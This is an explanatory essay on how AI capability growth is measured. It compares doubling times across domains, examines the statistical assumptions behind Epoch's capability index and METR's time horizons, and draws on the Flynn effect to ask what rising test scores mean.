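The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI calculates from METR's results that the doubling time for software tasks has been 4.2 months since late 2024, so the two abilities seem to have improved at almost the same speed.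 But three months earlier, AISI's estimate for cybersecurity was 8 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, also performed well above the new trend, and they solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test could hardly measure their ability.

A second group, Lyptus Research, estimated that the doubling time in cybersecurity has been 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *WeirdML Time Horizons* covers a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a doubling every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026. The shortest estimate, about 75 days, comes from *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which covers a collection of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program.

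| Domain | Doubling time in months | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Project Euler puzzles | 2.5 | 29-fold |
| Software (METR's newest estimate) | 3.6 | 10-fold |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4.7 | 6-fold |
| Unusual machine-learning problems | 4.8 | 6-fold |
| Cybersecurity (Lyptus) | 5.7 | 4-fold |

The two cybersecurity estimates differ more from each other than AISI's does from the machine learning estimate. Each group chose its own tasks, human experts, success threshold and period, and those choices apparently affect the estimates about as much as the domain does. The Project Euler figure is harder to attribute to these choices, because it is less than half of Lyptus's and agrees with METR's 2025 result that competition maths was near the fast end of the range.

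Time horizons differ between benchmarks much more than their growth rates do. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks and 14.5 hours on WeirdML, although both consist largely of writing code.

### Why Epoch's maths and software indices can't settle it

Epoch AI publishes versions of its general index, the ECI, for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 170 in maths and 164 in software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against comparing how fast the best models' maths and software scores have risen since 2024, because the method makes every domain rise at about the same pace as the general index.

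The general index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch first fits this formula to all the benchmarks together, which gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. To get a maths index, it keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its maths scores alone. It then rescales the results so that the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score the same as on the general index.

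Epoch's method can hide a difference in speed between abilities by absorbing it into the benchmarks' slopes. Suppose the general index rises by 14 points a year, and the best models' scores go from 10% to 90% in six months on a maths benchmark and in a year on a software benchmark. In the joint fit, the maths benchmark covers that range in 7 index points and the software benchmark in 14. The formula can match this only by giving the maths benchmark twice the slope (0.63 per point instead of 0.31). When Epoch then estimates maths capability with that slope, the models gain 7 points in six months, so the maths and software indices both rise by 14 points a year.

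The anchors have a similar effect because they fix the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) at 20 points in every domain.

So a point in maths isn't the same amount of improvement as a point in software. Astra's 170 means it does as well on maths benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a *general* ECI of 170. The scores show that Astra is better at maths than at software only in comparison with other models, and they don't show that maths is improving faster.

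The domain indices can show how one developer's models change relative to everyone else's. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher in software than on the general index. Their deficit in maths may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within 1 point of their general scores. But gaps of a few points are hard to interpret. Even on the general index, Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, and the domain indices use fewer benchmarks, so Astra's 3-point deficit to Fable 5.1 in software could be noise.

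### Which domains have sped up?

Researchers can detect diverging growth without a common unit by comparing each domain's rate of progress with its own earlier rate. Stretching or shifting a scale changes all of its slopes by the same factor, so this comparison doesn't depend on the units. If the rate doubles in one domain and stays the same in another, the two can't have improved at the same rate throughout.

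Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes this comparison for four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), an index of maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. Epoch fitted the maths index separately, so its slope isn't tied to the ECI's in the way described above. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the results of later models.

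The first three measures all sped up when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Their trends became roughly two to three times as steep, and there was also a one-off jump. WeirdML didn't speed up, and a single straight line fit it best. Its published time horizons also suggest this, rising sixfold in 17 months, from 6.2 hours for o1-preview in September 2024 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They would have risen about 16-fold if they had doubled every 4.2 months, the rate AISI calculated from METR's results.

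Epoch suggests that training explains the difference. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training models to work under these limits. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change in speed would be hard to detect. The time horizons at both ends of the 17 months are also uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, which could account for most of the shortfall.

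*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which measures four abilities instead of one, also shows signs of divergence. Progress on long agentic tasks seems to have accelerated with the latest releases. The two other axes with recent data show no slowdown, but no clear acceleration either.

AI systems may be improving slowly at learning from experience. In Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten abilities, GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4 in maths but no better at storing long-term memories. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues introduced EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game, and reported that AI systems struggle to get better at a task by attempting it repeatedly. This result covers only one generation of models, so it doesn't show how fast the ability is improving, but it suggests that the weakness remained in mid-2026.

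Progress in office work is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's general index and 7 points higher on its coding index, but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA v2, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. That test uses Elo ratings, which rank models by their results against each other, as in chess. A 45-point deficit means that Astra's work would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra's lower score may reflect less effort rather than less ability. A single release can't establish a trend, but anyone who looked only at the general index would have missed the drop.

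### How new benchmarks change the overall rate

When domains improve at different speeds, the overall rate depends on how many benchmarks cover each domain. Suppose that maths scores rise by 20 points every year and office-work scores by 8. An index averages the yearly gains on all its benchmarks. It starts with five benchmarks in each domain, and its makers add five more every year, either all in maths or all in office work.

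| Year | Benchmarks in total | Index gain if the new ones test maths | Index gain if they test office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| 4 | 25 | 17.6 | 10.4 |

For the same set of models, progress appears to speed up by a quarter in three years when the new benchmarks test maths, but to slow down by a quarter when they test office work.

Benchmarks probably accumulate in the domains that improve faster. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. An ability whose answers software can check is therefore likely to attract more benchmarks and improve faster. Models also reach near-perfect scores sooner in fast domains, which then need harder benchmarks. Epoch calculates a domain index only for models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the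 domain. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath doesn't count towards that minimum, so harder maths problems are needed. Other domains can be nearly absent from a general index. The general ECI contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 to build its cyber index.

The ECI is less vulnerable to this than a plain average. If maths always improves 2.5 times as fast as office work, the joint fit gives the two kinds of benchmark different slopes, and adding maths benchmarks needn't change the rate. But the choice of benchmarks matters when one domain speeds up and another doesn't, as may have happened with maths and WeirdML. An index with mostly maths benchmarks would then show a large acceleration, while one with mostly WeirdML-like benchmarks would show hardly any.

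Two existing indices may differ because abilities improve at different speeds. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Epoch's index with one from Anthropic. Todd couldn't find a clear explanation for the difference, but guesses that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, while maths drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's.

### Are the rates close enough for an average?

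Most of the estimated doubling times since 2024 are between about 3.5 and 6 months. An average of them may be good enough for some forecasts but not for others.

Suppose a forecaster assumes that the length of task models can manage in a domain doubles every 4 months, when it actually doubles every 5. Over three years, the forecaster expects 512-fold growth but the actual growth is 147-fold, so the forecast is too high by a factor of 3.5. But the domain reaches 512-fold growth after 45 months instead of 36, so a forecast of when models will manage tasks of that length is only nine months early. That error is tolerable next to the other uncertainties in these estimates.

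An average describes each domain much less well once it includes a slow one. Software ability that doubles every 4 months has three doublings a year, while Tesla's self-driving system has 0.6. The average is 1.8 doublings a year, or one every 6.7 months, which is much too slow for software and three times too fast for driving.

The error also matters more when a job needs several abilities. Suppose a job requires three more doublings in each of two abilities, one that doubles every 4 months and another that doubles every 20 months. At the average growth rate, AI would be ready for the job in 20 months. But the faster ability will take 12 months and the slower one 60, so AI won't be ready for the whole job for five years. METR similarly argues that the date when AI can automate AI research or the economy probably depends on the last skills it acquires.

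Maths, programming and cybersecurity have similar doubling times, but they are similar kinds of work, done on a computer and easy to check. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that benchmarks in those three fields hardly test the main skills of either. Nobody knows how slowly AI is improving at those skills.

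## Does one step on the scale mean the same amount at every level?

A developer whose best model goes from 130 to 140 on Epoch AI's index (the ECI) has gained 10 points, and so has one whose best model goes from 160 to 170. They have made equal progress only if a point represents the same amount of capability at both levels. Every comparison of growth rates relies on that assumption, including Epoch's comparison of 14 points a year with an earlier rate of 6.

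### How a score becomes a position

The ECI uses item response theory, a family of models that infer ability and test difficulty jointly from scores. Testing specialists developed it to compare pupils who had sat different exams. In the usual symbols, the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to every benchmark is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| score(m, b) | The share of benchmark b that model m should get right |
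| C_m | The model's capability, which is its ECI value |
| D_b | The benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50% |
| α_b | The benchmark's slope, or discrimination: how steeply scores rise around that level |
| σ | The link function, which turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. Epoch uses the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) |

Running the formula backwards turns a score into a position:

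C_m − D_b = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α_b

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of success. A score of 50% means odds of 1, and a score of 88% means odds of about 7.3. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is 2 units above it.

Moving from 2 to 3 raises a model's score from 88% to only 95%. So one unit can add 23 percentage points in the middle of a benchmark and 7 near the top. Under the formula, these are equal improvements because both multiply the odds by e, about 2.7.

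The slope sets how much of the scale a benchmark covers. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same rise takes about 13 points.

### One line for models that took different tests

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 27% on the easy benchmark, which puts it at −1. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The first score puts B at 2, and the second puts B 1 unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. Model C took only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so C is at 3. C is therefore 4 units above A, although they have no test in common.

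Real scores never fit together this neatly, and the slopes are unknown too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. The estimates are the values that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

The scores don't determine where the scale's zero goes or how large its unit is. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, because the gaps between them stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores the same. The Rosetta Stone paper therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

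GPT-5 scored 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Rosetta Stone paper's scale (2.65 against 1.81) but scores 15% higher on today's (150 against 130), which is another reason to ignore percentage gains in ECI. The yearly rate can still be converted. If we rescale the paper's results so that these two models score 130 and 150, its 0.55 units a year becomes about 13 points a year.

### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

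Choosing a zero and a unit doesn't make the steps unequal, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't. Lewis (2026) has a more serious objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To say how fast AI is improving, we need a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement.
2. The size of the steps on the ECI comes from the link function, which Epoch assumed.
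3. Other link functions fit the scores about as well and give different steps.
4. The fit also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. Without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.
5. Even if the steps were right, they would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and capability may not rise in proportion to that.

So Lewis concludes that the ECI can show that AI is improving but not how fast.

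The claim about other link functions has good support. The Rosetta Stone paper also tried a "clipped linear" curve, which rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. One curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the other 86.8%, so the data give almost no reason to prefer either.

Two curves can still give very different step sizes for the same improvement. If a logistic curve and a clipped linear one are equally steep at 50%, going from 27% to 50% is 1 unit on the logistic curve and 0.9 on the linear one. But going from 88% to 98% is 1.9 units on the logistic curve and only 0.4 on the linear one.

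This affects the whole index less than we might expect, because most models are tested on several benchmarks. When a model nearly saturates one benchmark, its score on a harder one may be in the middle of the range, where the two curves agree. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve would mainly change the gaps between neighbouring models rather than the broad trend.

Data can also help show which curve is right. Chess organisations once assumed that players' performances followed a normal distribution, but switched to a logistic curve because weaker players won more often than it predicted. The choice is harder to test for AI, because benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are few and noisy, whereas chess has an enormous number of games.

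The fifth premise doesn't depend on statistics. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better. Lewis points out that the value of a higher score also depends on the task. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time may be useless, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. But a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be valuable even if it rarely succeeded.

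### Three ways to fit the scores

How much the numbers mean depends on how much the analyst assumes. Item response theory includes both strict and permissive models, and the ECI is in between.

| Model | Assumption about the curves | Effect of one more unit of ability | Resulting scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | Same shape and same slope | Multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every test | Interval, in terms of log-odds |
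| Two-parameter (the ECI) | Same shape, different slopes | Multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on the test | Interval, if the shared shape is right |
| Mokken | Each curve only has to rise | Raises the expected score, or at least doesn't lower it | Ordinal |

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed the strictest of these models in 1960. Its unit has a clear meaning, because a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. But few real collections of tests fit the model. For example, a gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

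The Mokken model suits almost any data because it requires only that more capable AI models don't do worse than less capable ones. But this also means we can stretch one part of the capability scale and squeeze another, and every predicted score stays the same as long as we adjust the curves relating capability to score.

A version of this problem affects even the Rasch model. Suppose we replace each capability C with a "strength" equal to e^C, and do the same for difficulty. The Rasch formula then becomes

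score = strength / (strength + difficulty)

The new scale predicts exactly the same scores as the old one. But models at −1, 0 and 2 on the old scale are at 0.37, 1 and 7.4 on the new one, and a steady gain of one unit a year becomes growth by a factor of 2.7 a year. Both scales are legitimate ways to describe the odds of success, but equal improvements are equal differences on the old scale and equal ratios on the new one. We couldn't determine which one is "really" capability from any amount of benchmark data.

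The psychologist Joel Michell has made a similar objection to the whole field of psychological measurement. He argues that psychologists assume traits such as intelligence are quantities with equal steps, build that assumption into their statistical models, and report the results as measurements. He thinks they should first have tested whether the traits have this structure.

Michell's puzzle is that seemingly better tests would destroy the scale's equal steps, which come entirely from the gradual rise of the curves. If tests discriminated perfectly, every model below a test's difficulty would score 0% and every model above it would score 100%. We would know that a model that passes ten tests is better than one that passes nine, but we could no longer work out from the scores how far apart they are. Lewis suggests that perfect discrimination may not be better measurement, because a pass or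 fail carries less information than a probability. That reply works only if the gradual rise reflects something about ability rather than noise.

Some differences are still large enough to compare without a precise scale. Most people would agree that the United States differs more from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, though democracy has no unit. Likewise, the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 is clearly larger than the gap between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. But comparing 14 points a year with 6 means comparing distances that are much closer in size and lie in different parts of the scale.

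### Human time as a ruler

METR's time horizons avoid one of these problems, because METR doesn't derive a task's difficulty from AI scores. It pays skilled people to attempt each task, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the measure of difficulty. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a task typically gets about four attempts, and for 29% of the tasks METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid timings.

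A model then tries each task several times, usually eight. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR fits the formula to each model separately and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

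When β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a two-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1 on a 30-minute task, an 80% chance, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. On a four-hour task, its odds are 1 to 2, a 33% chance. If β were 0.5, the chance of success would fall more slowly as tasks got longer, and the 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be two hours.

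Measuring tasks by human time doesn't guarantee equal steps either. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty depends on time, requiring only that longer tasks not be easier on average. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so extra time adds little difficulty in that range, and it is close to a straight line elsewhere. It predicts held-out results better than METR's formula.

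The assumption that each doubling of the horizon is an equal step looks much better for horizons above half an hour, at least up to the length of the longest tasks in the data. All the leading models of 2026 have horizons above half an hour.

### A straight line and an exponential

In METR's formula, log h, the logarithm of the time horizon, serves as the capability term, but METR's charts show h itself. This is the main reason METR's results look exponential while the ECI looks linear.

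The Rosetta Stone paper estimated the conversion between the two by comparing models that had both a capability score and a time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The table follows an imaginary series of models that starts at GPT-4's capability of 1.60 and gains 0.55 units every year, the rate the paper found for the frontier.

| Year | Capability | Gain | Time horizon | Gain |
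|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 28 hours | 24 hours |

Capability rises in a straight line, while the time horizon grows 7.6-fold every year, which means that it doubles about every four months.

Lewis thinks the exponential may come from how people work rather than how AI improves. As a task gets harder for a person, the time they need rises steeply. A child who hasn't learned the times tables can still work out 7 × 8 fairly quickly, but might need years to solve a problem from a graduate maths exam. Studies of human response times also find that a less able person takes longer by some constant factor. METR found that its own engineers completed some tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than the people it had hired to establish how long the tasks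 take, but few would say the engineers are ten times as capable.

If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time a human needs by the same factor, the logarithm of that time is the more natural scale. But Lewis doesn't claim to have shown this. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so hours may be the right unit for some economic questions.

### Can one release outweigh everything before it?

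Lewis tests the unlogged scale by comparing two Claude models. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more capability (426 minutes) than all the progress from the first computers through Opus 4.5 (293 minutes).

The result depends on the estimate for Opus 4.6, which is unusually uncertain because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model properly. The table uses some of METR's alternative analyses for Opus 4.6 and keeps Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes.

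| Analysis | Opus 4.6 horizon | Gain over Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 719 minutes | 426 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 540 | About 247 |
| The lowest of METR's reasonable alternative curves | About 467 | About 174 |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 431 | 138 |

The gain is smaller than 293 minutes in all three alternatives, so the example fails. These comparisons are slightly unfair because another curve would also change Opus 4.5's estimate, though METR reports that the choice of curve usually affects other models less. Lewis also notes that on the 80% horizon, the step to Opus 4.6 was only 40% as large as the total gain before it.

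The argument still holds without this pair of models, because in any exponential growth, the gain over the latest doubling period is as large as everything that came before. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and capability is proportional to hours, then AI research adds more capability every four months than in the whole previous history of the field. Lewis finds the same pattern between Opus 4.1 and 4.5, where the estimates are more reliable.

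On a logarithmic scale, the same releases look ordinary. The increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.5's 293 minutes is 6.2 doublings, and the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings on the main estimate, or roughly 0.6 on private tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that each added hour is an equal step in capability, but it doesn't show that each doubling is.

### Epoch's case for a linear scale

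Epoch AI's claim that equal jumps in the ECI are equally impressive applies only to whatever the index itself measures. Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points, and so concedes much of Lewis's fifth premise.

The straight trend is one point in the index's favour, because Epoch didn't build it in. The formula contains no release dates, computing power or company names, so the trend could have been curved. But it is straight only in the units set by the logistic function. If capability were measured as e^C instead, the same models would follow an exponential trend.

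The match with METR's time horizons is better evidence. In the Rosetta Stone paper, capability scores explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A step on Epoch's scale, which derives difficulty from AI scores, corresponds to a fairly constant step on METR's, which derives difficulty from how long humans take. Similarly, scientists gained confidence in early thermometers partly because different liquids gave nearly the same readings.

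The two measures aren't fully independent, since both use a logistic curve and describe many of the same models. Lewis also finds that METR's log horizons rise almost linearly with the plain percentage of tasks solved, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about 6 percentage points. So the agreement may show only that two sets of test scores rise together, without any underlying unit of capability.

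Epoch's claim is about how "impressive" each step is, so another test is to ask people. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but many people were less impressed by the later step. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the progress less noticeable, and that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the steps were never tied to impressiveness. People's impressions are weak evidence about the scale's units, but if they can't count against the claim that equal steps are equally impressive, it is hard to see what could.

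It is safer to read the straight line as growth in the odds of success on a given benchmark. At 14 points a year, a model's odds of success rise about 19-fold a year on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and 3-fold on one with WeirdML's. This reading doesn't depend on what the true unit of capability is, and anyone can check it against the scores.

### How much do modelling choices change the horizons?

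The alternative analyses of Opus 4.6 come from a March 2026 METR research note on how much the time horizons depend on assumptions. METR wrote it after finding a mistake in its method that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the collection | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
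| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Usually small, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

A test by METR shows how the logistic curve can mislead. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people a few minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently everywhere, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

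Most of these corrections lower the newest models' horizons more than the older models', so they also slow the trend slightly. The horizon doubles 7.5 times between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If we cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 35% and leave GPT-4's unchanged, it doubles 6.9 times, and the average doubling time rises by only 9%.

Some errors could affect the rate more. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and that nobody outside METR has the data to check. If the people who timed the short tasks would have needed 16 hours for a task recorded as eight, METR would give a model that reached that level half the horizon it should, and would overestimate the doubling time.

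### METR's November 2026 update

Opus 4.6 was near the limit of what METR's old tasks could measure, since none was longer than 30 hours. METR added tasks that would take people far longer for the November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

Longer tasks extend the scale, but they are harder to time. In the March research note, METR found that 80% of its estimates of task length were within a factor of 4 of the true value, compared with a factor of 3 for a single timed attempt. It also warned that the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest.

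The update also includes work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A result like the first one can't give a growth rate on any of these scales, because in both Epoch's formula and METR's, a score of zero is compatible with any ability far enough below the task's difficulty. Models might have been improving at designing evaluations for years, or not at all, and still have scored zero.

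### Epoch's Bayesian revision

In November 2026 Epoch changed how it estimates the ECI. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch wanted better-justified estimates of uncertainty and a way to compare models directly. The formula is the same, but the new method produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of one best value. Epoch reports the average and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, if the assumptions are right.

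Those ranges don't cover doubts about the assumptions. All the plausible values come from the same logistic curve, so a narrow range doesn't mean the steps are equal. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty because Epoch measures every other model relative to them.

The new method also can't represent a perfect score. On a logistic curve, no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, and the distribution Epoch uses for the scatter of scores can't produce 0% or 100%. Epoch therefore records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the formula places that score 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. The figure would be 22 points if Epoch had chosen 99%, and 44 if it had chosen 99.99%.

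The fit uses all of a model's results and allows for noise, so no model's ECI depends on one score in this way. Epoch also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the choice of clipping does affect the index. The strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores, so any distortion would probably be largest at the end of the trend, where forecasters look for signs of a change in speed.

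Even ordinary high scores provide little information about how capable a model is. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates the ECI implied by a single result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4, and 4 points is more than three months of progress at 14 points a year.

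## What did the Flynn effect show about rising test scores?

In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, found that average scores on intelligence tests had been rising for decades. Those tests share a general factor, as AI benchmarks do, so the rise seemed to show that people had become more intelligent. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the rise was in general intelligence, but the methods they use to study this question also work for other rising test scores.

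### The size of the gains

The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a large sample of the population, then sets the average score to 100 and the standard deviation to 15. Each new edition resets the average to 100, which hides any change in how well the population performs. Flynn found the change by comparing the scores of people who had taken two tests with averages set in different years. If a group scores 106 by the standards of 1950 and 100 by those of 1970, the population gained about 6 points between those years.

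Flynn's 1984 paper combined 73 studies covering about 7,500 participants. White Americans gained 13.8 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points per decade, according to Simply Psychology's *The Flynn Effect*. In 1987 Flynn reported gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation in 14 countries. Young Dutch men gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982 on a Raven's matrices test.

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million participants tested between 1909 and 2013. It found that IQ gains varied by type of test.

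| Kind of test | Example of a task | Average gain per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (reasoning) | Continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4.1 points |
| Spatial | Recognise a cube after a rotation | 3.0 points |
| Full-scale (a whole battery) | A mixture of tasks | 2.8 points |
| Crystallized (knowledge) | Name the capital of a country | 2.1 points |

The rate of increase also changed over time. Fluid scores rose 9.3 points per decade between 1924 and 1935, but only 2.0 between 1938 and 1952. The rate then recovered to 4.3 until 1985 and fell to 2.2 after that. Crystallized scores almost stopped rising after 1987. The popular figure of 3 points per decade comes from American data and is a poor guide to many other places and periods.

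Single subtests differed even more. In Flynn's later figures for American children, scores on Similarities rose by about 24 points between 1947 and 2002, while scores on Arithmetic rose by about 2. (Similarities asks what two things have in common.)

Gains can also differ between strong and weak test-takers. Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* describes a comparison of two groups of Spanish children tested 30 years apart, in which the average rose by 9.7 points but the top half of scorers hardly gained.

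### Flynn's paradox

The gains are hard to interpret as real gains in intelligence, because that would mean earlier generations were severely impaired. Flynn calculated that the average American of 1900 would have scored 67 on a test from 2000. Psychologists have traditionally treated a score below 70 as a sign of intellectual disability. With the usual spread of scores, 58% of Americans in 1900 would have fallen below that line, yet Americans of that time ran farms, businesses and a government.

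According to Wikipedia, the psychologist Ulric Neisser calculated that, by the standards of 1997, the average American child of 1932 had an IQ of about 80 and nearly a quarter of children would have counted as "deficient".

In 1952, about 2% of young Dutch men scored above 130, a common threshold for giftedness. After the average rose by 20 points, about 25% would have done so by the 1952 standards. Flynn argued that such a rise should have produced a cultural renaissance in the Netherlands, and that nobody had noticed one.

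Flynn writes in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that rising scores meant either that children had become far brighter than their parents or that IQ tests were, at least in some circumstances, poor measures of intelligence. In 1987 he chose the second explanation and argued that the tests measured only a minor kind of abstract problem-solving.

### Equal ability, unequal scores

To compare two generations, we need a test on which people of equal ability can expect equal scores, whichever generation they belong to. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. They check it by adding an intercept to Spearman's equation for each subtest:

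score = intercept + loading × ability + remainder

The loading is the number of points that one more unit of ability adds. The intercept is the expected score of a person whose ability is zero, and we can set that zero anywhere, such as at the older generation's average. The check has several levels, each including those above it.

| Level | What must be the same in both generations | What researchers can then compare |
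|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests depend on which abilities | The general structure of abilities |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences in ability within each generation |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average ability between generations |

Suppose people born in 1940 and 1980 take three subtests. The older group averages 10 points on each, and we set its average ability to 0. The younger group's total is 6 points higher. This could be because its average ability is 1 unit higher, or because schools and magazines have made everyone better at pattern puzzles while ability has stayed the same.

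| Subtest | Loading | Born in 1940 | Born in 1980, if ability rose | Born in 1980, if only puzzle practice rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 3 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Pattern puzzles | 1 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Total | | 30 | 36 | 36 |

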